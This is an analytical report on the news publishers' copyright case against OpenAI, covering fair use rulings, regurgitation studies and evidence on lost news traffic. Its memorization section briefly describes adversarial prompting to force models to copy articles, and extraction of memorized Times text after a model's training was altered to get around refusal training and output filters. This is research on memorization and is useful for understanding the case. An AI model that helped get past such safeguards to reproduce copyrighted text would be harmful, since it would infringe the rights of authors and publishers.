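His reasoning on dilution starts from copyright's purpose of giving people a reason to create. Ordinary copying produces a substitute for one work, while training on many works can produce a tool that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. If readers buy those works, fewer people will find it worthwhile to write, even if the new works contain no sentences from existing books. In his view, this harm counts under the fourth factor, which concerns how the copying affects the market. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt because teaching children does not create such a tool.

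Chhabria accepted that a rival book is lawful if it borrows no protected expression, which is the usual objection to counting such books as market harm. But the use at issue is the training, and the fourth fair use factor concerns how that use affects the market. This reading of the statute is coherent but novel. It requires evidence that the copying caused the flood of rival books, because a model trained on other text might have produced them anyway.

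The authors lost because they had barely raised the theory and had no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general and that it affected only the 13 authors in the case.

### The legal search engine that lost

Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence is the ruling most useful to publishers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law, and add them to court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

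Ross, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The great passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes, so Ross's software learned partly from matches that Westlaw's editors had made.

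In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting in a Delaware trial court, largely left fair use to a jury in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence. On February 11, 2025, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, revised that decision and rejected fair use without a trial. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, this was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training. He found that Ross had copied to build a competitor, and he counted possible harm to a market for AI training data against fair use. Chhabria later dismissed that kind of loss as circular. Bibas let Ross appeal before trial. He acknowledged that the questions of fair use and originality were both "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets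 oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed the lower court's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

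Ross's best argument was that the copying took place during training and its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court acknowledged that the training step might make a slight difference, then looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best".

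Ross also relied on Google Books and on cases that let programmers copy software to reach its unprotected functions. The court distinguished Google Books because Google's tool could lead people to buy books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. It distinguished the software cases because the copying in them was necessary, whereas Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions but used headnotes because they made the work easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The court also gave no weight to the fact that Ross had taken less than 0.1 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because it regarded each headnote as a complete work.

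Ross lost even though its output contained no protected text, which weakens many AI companies' position that copying during training is legally safe as long as the output contains none.

The ruling has clear limits, though. Ross's system generated no new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the appeal was argued that the system also competed with its source more directly than the models of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms switched, whereas a general-purpose model has no single rival of that kind.

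Advocates disagree about how broadly the reasoning applies. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group, Madigan (2026) argues the point in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The merger objection concerns whether the headnotes deserved protection, so it would help OpenAI little with full articles. Ross intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

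### Which rulings Stein has to follow

As a federal trial judge in Manhattan, Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, so Warhol and Google Books bind him. Bartz, Kadrey and both Ross rulings come from courts in other circuits, so he may adopt their reasoning if it convinces him but doesn't have to. An appeals court's opinion usually carries more weight than a trial judge's, but Ross is about a different kind of system, while Bartz and Kadrey are about language models.

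Chhabria's account of dilution has less force still. Meta won, so the account wasn't needed for the result, and lawyers call such remarks dicta.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), an ally of the publishers, told Stein that Warhol significantly undermines the fair use decisions on which OpenAI and Microsoft rely. Warhol does override any earlier Second Circuit reasoning that conflicts with it, such as the idea that new meaning alone makes a use transformative. But Google Books rested on a new purpose, and the Supreme Court quoted that decision with approval in Warhol. Stein can't treat Google Books as overruled, though he can hold that OpenAI's facts differ from Google's.

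The Second Circuit's other precedents help both sides. In 1994, it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied journal articles for their files, because the copies served much the same purpose as the originals. In 2018, it ruled against TVEyes, which let customers search television broadcasts and watch clips. The court found the service somewhat transformative but still rejected its fair use defense, largely because TVEyes had deprived Fox News of licensing revenue. The publishers could therefore still win even if a court found that training is transformative.

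OpenAI cites a newer decision, Romanova v. Amilus (2025), in which the Second Circuit ruled for a photographer whose picture a website had republished. The court listed accepted reasons for copying, including providing a valuable public service without giving the public access to the copy. OpenAI describes training this way.

### Applying the test to news

The two sides disagree from the start about what the use is. PayAuthors reports that the publishers say copying articles, whether to train models or to ground answers, serves the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. OpenAI replies that the publishers are confusing pretraining with Browse, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

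OpenAI has the stronger argument that training and grounding should be analyzed as separate uses. In Warhol, the Supreme Court considered the making of a picture separately from a later license to print it, and training and grounding are at least as distinct. But a judge can still consider what the training was for. In Ross, the Third Circuit treated the finished product as evidence of the purpose.

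Under that approach, the outcome could depend on when OpenAI trained a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before it had ChatGPT or a product that answered questions about the news. A model it trained after introducing Browse was arguably meant, in part, for a service that reports current events. The publishers' claim about purpose would be stronger for the later model, though news would still be a small part of what people used it for.

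At the second step, OpenAI says its purpose is to distill patterns of language and facts about the world. The part about language is convincing. If someone asks ChatGPT for a wedding toast, the article on bus brakes has contributed very slightly to the toast's grammar, and nobody would have read the article for its grammar.

The part about facts is weaker, because telling people facts is what a newspaper does. If someone asks the same model why the city's buses were unsafe, and it answers from what it learned in training, the article has served something close to its original purpose. OpenAI replies that the Google Books ruling favors tools that make such facts easier to find. That is a good defense of the answer, but it doesn't show that the purpose is new. Google's tool also told searchers which book a fact came from, while a model answering from training alone usually doesn't name its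 source and may be unable to.

The publishers' description, by contrast, is too broad. If the purpose is "informing readers", almost every nonfiction use shares it. Google Books and most of the books in it informed readers, yet the Second Circuit found that their purposes differed. To win this step, the publishers would need Stein to accept a narrower purpose, such as answering questions about events that the Times has reported. People do use ChatGPT for that, but it is one of thousands of uses, and the same training serves all of them.

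The publishers say the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to generalize. This argument belongs to the fourth step, and the Third Circuit's line about ease fits it well. So does a comparison with Google, which had to scan a particular book to make that book searchable, whereas OpenAI did not need any particular Times article to teach a model English. OpenAI states in its memorandum that it collected a broad range of text and did not target news.

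Still, the admission is less damaging than it sounds. Under Warhol, a separate justification matters most when the purposes are highly similar, so the publishers first need to make progress at the second step. Another problem with the argument is that a model could do without any one newspaper, novel or blog, but not necessarily without all of them. If a developer must show that it needed each source, the defense fails for every source, however transformative the training as a whole. OpenAI can probably show that it needed a large and varied collection, if that is all that's required. No binding precedent establishes which standard is right.

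The second and third fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, add little. OpenAI calls the articles highly factual and says some, such as a 1976 Winter Olympics television schedule, have almost no copyright protection. That argument is fair for the schedule but much weaker for a long investigation. The publishers stress that OpenAI copied articles whole. Under Google Books, which binds Stein, copying whole works matters less if the public can't see the copies.

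If the publishers argue that the models did not need news to generalize, they may weaken their own case on the fourth factor. To use Chhabria's theory, they would have to show that training on copied work helped ChatGPT compete with them, but a model that did not need news to generalize might compete just as well without it. The publishers can avoid this problem by arguing that news gave the models knowledge of particular events, even though it wasn't needed for general ability. But then much of the harm comes from facts, which copyright does not protect.

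The dilution argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of journalism than others. A model can produce large numbers of recipes and gardening tips from its training alone, and the Times sells recipes, but that training won't include what a city council decided last night. OpenAI makes a similar argument, saying that people who learn old facts from ChatGPT still want breaking news. Grounding can supply last night's decision, but the publishers would have to challenge that copying separately.

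Under current law, Stein is more likely than not to find pretraining transformative. Google Books binds him, and its facts are closer to OpenAI's than those of any Second Circuit ruling against a copier. The judges who weighed fair use for language models in Bartz and Kadrey also both found training transformative. Ross gives him a reasonable basis for disagreeing, particularly about models built after OpenAI began answering questions about current events. If he finds training transformative, the publishers can still win on market harm, but they will need the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in Kadrey never gathered.

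## How often do chatbots repeat news articles?

OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on the public not seeing its copies of articles. How often ChatGPT shows users copied text therefore matters to both the claim over training and any claim over output. OpenAI says ChatGPT almost never shows copied text, while the publishers say OpenAI's figures are based on a damaged record.

### How a model comes to repeat a passage

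A language model produces text one word at a time, choosing each word according to the probabilities it has learned. To repeat a 50-word passage, it has to choose the article's word 50 times in a row. If it gives each of those words a 50 percent probability, its chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion, but at 99 percent per word, the chance is about 60 percent. Training on the passage hundreds of times can bring a model close to 99 percent per word.

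In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common phrase from a popular copyrighted passage. A model learns "four score and seven years ago" because the words appear all over the web, and it can learn a much-quoted paragraph of a news story the same way. News is especially prone to this because many sites republish the same wire report, while an old table of sports results probably appears in very few places.

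OpenAI tries to prevent repetition at several points. It removes duplicate passages from its training data, and since GPT-3 it has looked for near-duplicates too. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, a filter checks each answer against a list of passages that OpenAI found, through testing, its models were likely to repeat. The list covers only part of the training data, because checking every answer against trillions of words isn't feasible, so a passage missed in testing could get through.

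### What the court studies found

The main studies in the publishers' case are public mostly through OpenAI's description of them:

| Who ran the study | What they tested | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim repetitions |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, giving more than 68,000 outputs | No repetitions |
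| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles, one per news outlet | On average, 2.3 percent of an article's text |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Partial text from under 2.6 percent of these publishers' articles, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those |

OpenAI relies most on the first result, 24 conversations out of 20 million, which is 0.00012 percent, or about one in 833,000. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates in real conversations, from 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002 percent for The Intercept. The longest passages OpenAI reports from those searches had 29 and 43 words, no more than a sentence or two of the bus article.

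The Intercept has published far fewer articles than the Times, so there is less for ChatGPT to repeat. The Intercept's lower rate therefore does not mean that ChatGPT treats its articles differently.

The sample is large enough that chance isn't a serious problem. If OpenAI drew it at random, the true rate is probably between 0.00008 and 0.00018 percent. It is less clear what the rate measures and whether the sample represents how people use ChatGPT.

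### What a tiny rate means

Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the news. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers estimate that less than 0.01 percent of conversations relate to their claims about output, which would be fewer than 2,000 in the sample. If all 24 repetitions are among these, the rate in that group is more than 1 percent, about 10,000 times the rate OpenAI quotes.

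The higher figure is rough, because the publishers estimated it before they had the sample, and it covers conversations chosen for their connection to the alleged copying. But it shows how much the rate depends on which conversations are counted. OpenAI's figure is better for judging what ChatGPT is for, since a product that repeats articles once in 833,000 conversations clearly has other purposes. It is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks about a particular article.

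The total number of repetitions depends on the number of conversations as well as the rate. OpenAI has acknowledged retaining "tens of billions" of conversations, according to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*. At the sample's rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 repetitions. The Times could sue over any that infringe, even if they are rare. But courts award statutory damages per work, not per copy, and many of the 12,000 might come from the same popular articles or be too short to infringe.

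The studies also don't cover everything the publishers complain about. OpenAI's expert counted verbatim repetition, but the publishers also accuse ChatGPT of summarizing their articles too closely. A summary that follows an article's structure and expression can infringe without repeating a long run of words. The models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's later models.

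### Filters and missing conversations

According to MediaPost, the publishers say OpenAI added filters specifically for their articles after they sued. If so, a low rate of repetition in later conversations would be weak evidence of how often ChatGPT repeated the articles before the lawsuit.

OpenAI's later filters don't seem to be the main reason the rate of repetition is so low. According to OpenAI, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged repetitions across 108 million conversations in their opening reports. That total matches the 20 million sample plus the 88 million conversations from before OpenAI installed its filter. Even if all 68 came from the older set, the rate there would be under 0.00008 percent, lower than in the sample. This is only a partial check, because the experts may not have searched both sets equally well and OpenAI was already training its models to refuse such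 requests.

Missing data is a more serious complaint. In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample. Some of the originals were gone because OpenAI had kept deleting data after Wang ordered it to stop, and others had failed during processing. The publishers say the replacements left the sample with too few conversations that used grounding.

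OpenAI also made 19 billion redactions to the first version it handed over, which Wang called "unusable". In January 2026 it supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers say the remaining ones hide some of their names and web addresses, making copied articles harder to find.

If 2 million conversations were replaced, and the chatbot repeated articles in them at 100 times the observed rate, they would have contained about 240 repetitions. That would bring the total to roughly 260, or one in about 76,000 conversations, which is much higher than the rate OpenAI gives but still low.

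The shortage of grounding conversations, in which a model fetches an article, is harder to correct for. The model can copy from the fetched page without having memorized anything. A sample with too few of these conversations may be adequate for judging what the models memorized but misleading about how often ChatGPT shows users text from news sites.

OpenAI had also investigated regurgitation in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. According to the News Plaintiffs, its staff assembled sets of Times articles, kept the material they considered likely to be regurgitated, and searched ChatGPT conversations for publishers' text. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the project addressed a different but closely related question. The results are blacked out in the public version of the motion. They could be more informative than either side's later studies because OpenAI had access to data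 that the publishers never saw.

The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They also want him to find that a proper set of logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" grounding (basing answers on their articles) and repetition of those articles. If he agrees, a jury would have to accept nearly the opposite of what OpenAI's figure suggests. The finding would be a penalty for how OpenAI handled the evidence, so it would not show that ChatGPT often repeats articles.

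### What forced copying can show

Searching real conversations shows what users received, but not everything a model can repeat, because most users never ask for an old news article. The other studies come closer to testing what a model can repeat.

The study produced 68,000 outputs but tested only 710 articles, with almost 100 outputs for each, so its result is less reassuring than the number of outputs suggests. Finding no repetition in 710 randomly chosen articles is statistically compatible with similar prompts being able to reproduce as many as 0.4 percent of all the articles, which would be more than 40,000 of the 10.8 million works in the case.

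The study covers only 19 articles, and its 2.3 percent average could hide large differences among them. The average would be the same if one article were repeated at 44 percent and the other 18 not at all. Because the study uses one article per outlet, it includes only one from the Times, which owns more than half the works in the case.

The publishers' experts tested far more, with a success rate of under 2.6 percent. At 2.6 percent, the six million articles the Times is suing over would yield more than 150,000 successes. OpenAI replies that the experts used non-public models and settings unavailable in the ordinary ChatGPT. It adds that they extracted under 4.4 percent of each article on average, well below the 16 percent that the plaintiffs' experts got in the Google Books case.

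A long passage can be a small percentage of a book, though. In the authors' case, the longest continuous excerpt that the plaintiffs' expert got from more than 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the book, but it is longer than the whole bus article.

Forced copying is good evidence that a model has memorized a passage but weak evidence that a newspaper loses readers, because nobody would send millions of prompts to avoid paying for a subscription. The distinction also applies to the Times's original exhibit of copied answers. At a January 2025 hearing, the publishers' lawyers said ChatGPT had repeated articles when asked about subjects the Times covered, while OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the prompts were manipulated, according to Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI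 to go forward* (2025). OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind the exhibit in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Without those prompts, an outsider can't tell whether an ordinary reader would have received the same answers.

### Independent research on memorization

Researchers outside the lawsuits have found much more extensive memorization of some works. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered an entire Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In Kadrey, by contrast, experts could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Llama. The popularity of the Harry Potter books probably explains much of the difference, since passages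 from them appear all over the web.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where a model's parameters hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to produce it. Some memorized text can't be extracted, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the passage. Cooper also describes an experiment in which Javi Rando and Florian Tramèr extracted pieces of Times articles from ChatGPT after additional training had altered the model. The result suggests that safeguards in the ordinary version can hide memorized news without removing it.

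Researchers usually treat a match as evidence of memorization only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be common phrases or text supplied in the prompt. By that standard, the 43-word passage in the publishers' case is long enough to count as evidence, but the 29-word passage is too short. The standard is meant to identify memorization and doesn't determine whether a passage infringes copyright.

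Cooper wrote the paper to criticize a study that claimed altered models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. That study counted matches of only five words, and its prompts included detailed summaries that could reveal the original wording. Cooper accepts that the study also found real continuous passages of hundreds of words, but considers the percentages unreliable. People preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the study as evidence.

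### Does the model itself contain a copy?

If a model has memorized an article, a court could decide that the model is itself a copy, even if no user ever sees the text. Two European courts reached different conclusions about this in November 2025.

A regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI's models had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store learned patterns, not particular texts. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced them by chance, so the parameters must contain them, and that storing them this way counts as reproduction under copyright law. It also found that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover such copies.

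A week earlier in London, Justice Joanna Smith had rejected the photo agency Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Smith held that it was not, because its parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

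The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. The courts also applied different statutes. A model could therefore contain copies of a few of the works it was trained on but not of the millions of others.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and GEMA's victory over OpenAI was still under appeal in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de. That month, the same Munich court largely ruled for GEMA against the AI music company Suno, barring it from copying certain songs or using them for training without permission. That decision was not yet final.

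Stein doesn't have to follow either court, but the Munich reasoning would fit American law fairly well. The Copyright Act's definition of a copy includes objects from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine". If Stein applied that definition to models, OpenAI might make a new copy of every memorized article each time it put a model on another server. That would strengthen the Times's request to destroy the models, although fair use could still excuse the copying. The theory would cover only memorized articles, so the most important number would be the share of articles that experts could extract, not how often users received them.

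## Do AI answers take readers from news sites?

A chatbot can take a reader from a newspaper without repeating any of its sentences. For example, someone who learns from ChatGPT that a city knew about faulty brakes may see no reason to open the article that reported it. The publishers say this is happening on a large scale. OpenAI says its expert looked for such an effect and found none.

### Microsoft's figures and the unsealed messages

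Some of the publishers' best evidence comes from Microsoft, which compared how often people clicked through to news sites from Bing and from its chatbot Copilot. Davies and Guaglione report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (2026) that the click-through rate for the websites of the Times and the Daily News group was 83 to 93 percent lower in Copilot than in Bing. If 20 out of 100 people who saw a link to the bus article in Bing clicked on it, one to three out of 100 would click on it in Copilot.

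The comparison shows that Copilot sends few readers to these sites, but not how many readers the sites lost. People ask chatbots many things they would never have typed into a search engine, and those questions took no visits away from news sites. Someone looking for a particular Times article probably uses Bing and then clicks, which raises Bing's rate. The total loss also depends on how many people switched from Bing to Copilot. The figures do not directly measure ChatGPT's effect.

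The click-through figures became public on September 17, 2026, in court filings that also contain internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. He called them an "existential threat" to publishers. A Microsoft executive wrote that the companies had started a "doom loop" that would damage both their models and the web. The executive's reasoning was probably that sites with fewer visitors will publish less, leaving the models with less to use. Kopit Levien made a similar forecast in Cannes.

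Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that talking to chatbots had substituted for going to the source, because the chatbot was "giving you the information right there". According to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*, a director at Microsoft called the use of other people's work "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

These statements are hard to dismiss, because the people who made them knew the products well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm to publishers. But the publishers' lawyers picked the quotations from a very large record, and none of them includes a figure for how many readers any newspaper lost. Turley was partly making a prediction. The remark about theft is a moral judgment, not evidence about traffic. Nadella's testimony may even help the companies legally, because he described people getting information, which copyright does not protect.

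### An experiment on Google's AI Overviews

The best independent evidence concerns Google, which is not a defendant. Its AI Overviews are summaries that usually appear above the links in search results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested their effect on 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer.

The participants installed a browser extension, which assigned them to groups at random. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up. The remaining participants were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page. Each person took part for two weeks in early 2026. Over 95 percent of the first two groups either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

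PPC Land reports that in the June revision of the paper, people who saw Google's AI Overviews clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search that produced one, compared with 0.62 times for people whose overviews were hidden, a 39.8 percent reduction. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference.

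Google has said the clicks people still make after seeing an overview are of higher quality. The experiment found no sign of this. People spent about as long on the websites they visited, and went back to the search page about as often, whether or not the extension hid the overviews. They also searched about as often, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

The 39.8 percent figure applies only to searches with an overview, which were about 41 percent of the total. Across all searches, people in the ordinary group made 0.53 outside clicks per search. Without overviews they would have made about 0.63, so the overall loss was roughly 16 percent.

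The study covers all kinds of websites, so the loss for news sites could be larger or smaller. It also does not measure revenue. The Times may be less exposed than many publishers, because the study found a clear effect for searches that asked for information but did not detect one for searches aimed at reaching a particular site. Someone who searches Google for "New York Times" wants the newspaper, and an AI summary is a poor replacement. Sites whose visitors mostly arrive with questions, such as those about a symptom or a laptop, are more exposed.

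Earlier studies compared searches that produced an overview with searches that did not. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses data from 2025, people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. This comparison could mislead if Google shows overviews mainly for questions that need no click. The experiment suggests this is a minor problem. In its April draft, searches whose overview was hidden averaged 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the 0.66 for searches in the same group that had no overview to hide.

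Publishers' own reports also show a decline, but a smaller one. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the trade group Digital Content Next surveyed its sector in mid-2025 and found that visits from Google had fallen by a median of 10 percent from a year earlier. The survey covered only eight weeks and could not separate the effect of AI from other causes. The group also represents companies that want AI developers to pay them.

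Evidence about ChatGPT is much thinner. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) covers the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to Google's introduction of AI Overviews in May 2024. It says it is unclear whether, or how quickly, news publishers lost traffic after ChatGPT appeared. The best-documented losses therefore come from Google, which the Times has not sued.

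The AI Mode group provides limited evidence of how chatbots in general affect visits to websites. People who stayed in the group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than the ordinary group. But many participants dropped out or found ways around the chatbot, and those who remained may have been unusually happy to read its answers instead of visiting websites. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

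### Pages crawled and visitors sent

The publishers' brief also compares how many pages a company's crawlers collect with how many visitors it sends back. It cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and sells tools for controlling crawlers. According to PPC Land, he said that Google collected two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015. By June 2025, the figure was 18 pages per visitor for Google and 1,500 for OpenAI.

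Other Cloudflare figures put OpenAI's ratio at 1,091 in mid-2025, so the number depends on when and how someone measures it. A dashboard Cloudflare opened in July 2026 showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000.

These ratios support Sulzberger's argument that search engines gave publishers something in return for their pages and that chatbots give much less, but they do not measure lost readers. If OpenAI collected twice as many pages for training and nothing else changed, its ratio would double, though the Times would have lost no readers. The ratio can also understate a problem, because a stored page counts only once even if it is used in thousands of answers.

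### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to study whether people visit the publishers' websites less after they start using ChatGPT. He analyzed data on individual users and found no effect, according to OpenAI. He had too little of this data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined total traffic to their sites and again found no effect.

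OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized this work but offered no statistical study of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced traffic. That is a serious gap in the publishers' evidence. Goldfarb's study is also more relevant than the Google experiment because it examines the product at issue in the lawsuit and the plaintiffs' websites.

Its main weakness is that people decide for themselves when to start using ChatGPT. Suppose someone becomes more interested in politics before an election, starts asking ChatGPT about it and also reads more of the Times. The extra reading could hide visits that ChatGPT replaced. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random.

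A study that finds no effect may also have missed a small one. People's reading habits vary so much from month to month that a 3 percent decline could easily go undetected, though it could still matter to a company that sells advertising. OpenAI's summary of the study gives no margin of error. If much of the data comes from ChatGPT's first years, when it was less able to answer questions about current events, the result may not apply to the product people use now.

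Goldfarb's finding and Turley's message can both be accurate. ChatGPT may replace many visits to recipe blogs, reference sites and forums while having little effect on visits to the Times. Turley may also have been right about where the products were heading, even if the effect was still too small to detect.

OpenAI also cites the publishers' success as evidence. It told Stein that the Times had more than 12 million subscribers in 2025, beating its target, and should reach its next target, 15 million, on schedule in 2027. But subscriptions may respond slowly to lost traffic. A longtime subscriber is unlikely to cancel because ChatGPT answered a question. The Times is more likely to lose occasional visitors who would have read a few articles and subscribed the next year, and that loss wouldn't appear in today's subscriber count.

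A company's accounts can quickly become out of date as evidence, as happened with Ziff Davis. OpenAI cited Ziff Davis's revenue growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and noted that the company's annual report for that year did not identify generative AI as a material risk. But on August 6, 2026, a month before OpenAI filed its brief, Ziff Davis reduced the stated value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. People ask AI systems many health questions, but the write-down does not prove that AI caused the decline. If AI did cause it, Google's overviews may have contributed more than ChatGPT.

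### Losing readers to facts or to copied wording

Proving that chatbots take readers would not be enough for the publishers, because copyright law doesn't count every lost reader as harm. For example, if the Times reports that a bus had faulty brakes, it doesn't own that fact, so losing readers to a chatbot that reports it in new words wouldn't count. Copyright does protect the article's wording, so losing readers to a chatbot that repeats the article would count. A close summary could be treated either way.

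OpenAI relies on the Google Books ruling, which generally does not count sales lost because people got facts from the copy. It also cites a 2004 ruling by the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, in a case about critics who had quoted from the manual of the self-help group NXIVM. The court said the test is how the use of the plaintiff's expression affects the plaintiff's market, not how the defendant's whole work affects it. OpenAI says the publishers' experts describe only losses that these rulings exclude, because they argue that ChatGPT meets people's demand for information.

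According to the newspapers' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), Copilot gave out the entire text of a Chicago Tribune article on March 22, 2024, one day after it was published, with no prominent link to the Tribune's website. Copilot also reproduced nearly all of a New York Daily News article about the Yankees' schedule during an eclipse. A person who received either answer would have had little reason to visit the newspaper's website. The examples are strong evidence of what Copilot could do in 2024, but they do not show how often it reproduced articles this way.

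None of the traffic measures separates these kinds of loss. A visit that Copilot replaced with two new sentences counts the same in Microsoft's click-through figures as one it replaced with a complete article. OpenAI counted one verbatim repetition in about 833,000 conversations. Even if every repetition replaced a visit to a newspaper's site, the effect would be too small to notice in its traffic. OpenAI's count has gaps, but if ChatGPT is taking many readers from the Times, it is probably doing so mostly by giving them facts rather than repeating articles.

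The publishers can answer that the companies copied whole articles to obtain those facts, so the copying caused the loss whatever words the chatbot used. The Third Circuit's decision supports them, because Ross lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes it had copied. The Google Books decision, which binds Stein, is harder for them to distinguish. But it concerned scattered snippets, while a chatbot can answer a reader's whole question and any follow-up. The publishers would have to persuade Stein that this difference matters even when every answer is in new words.

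### Who has to prove market harm

Fair use is a defense, so the company that relies on it generally has to prove it. The Second Circuit applied this rule to market harm in 2021, before the Warhol case reached the Supreme Court. It said that the copyright owner must identify the relevant market, but the copier must prove that its use does not compete there.

The publishers are therefore mostly right about the burden of proof, and they can still win without a traffic study. In 2024, the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that scanned books and lent out digital copies for free. The Archive had offered expert studies that found no harm to sales, and the book publishers won without offering statistics of their own. But the Archive was lending complete books, which are an obvious substitute for the same books in a shop. A model trained on an article is much less obviously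 a substitute for that article, so Stein may want more evidence from the newspapers.

The burden of proof also doesn't turn losses caused by the use of facts into losses caused by the copying of expression. If Stein decides that answers in new words do no harm that copyright recognizes, OpenAI will not need Goldfarb's study to defend them. Otherwise, the study becomes one of OpenAI's most important pieces of evidence, and Stein would have to decide whether a reasonable jury could doubt it given Microsoft's click-through figures and Turley's message. If a jury could, he could not rule for OpenAI on market harm without a trial.

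### A flood of cheap articles

The publishers also use the market dilution theory that Judge Chhabria described in Kadrey. They say AI lets people fill the web with cheap imitation news, which they call "pink slime". Using OpenAI's published prices, they calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times spends about $4,000 on average to produce each work.

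The publishers' example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Some of its sites pose as local newsrooms and others as hobby sites. The publishers had already asked the court in September 2025 to make OpenAI disclose how such operations use its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025). They said the sites were taking traffic and revenue from reputable publishers.

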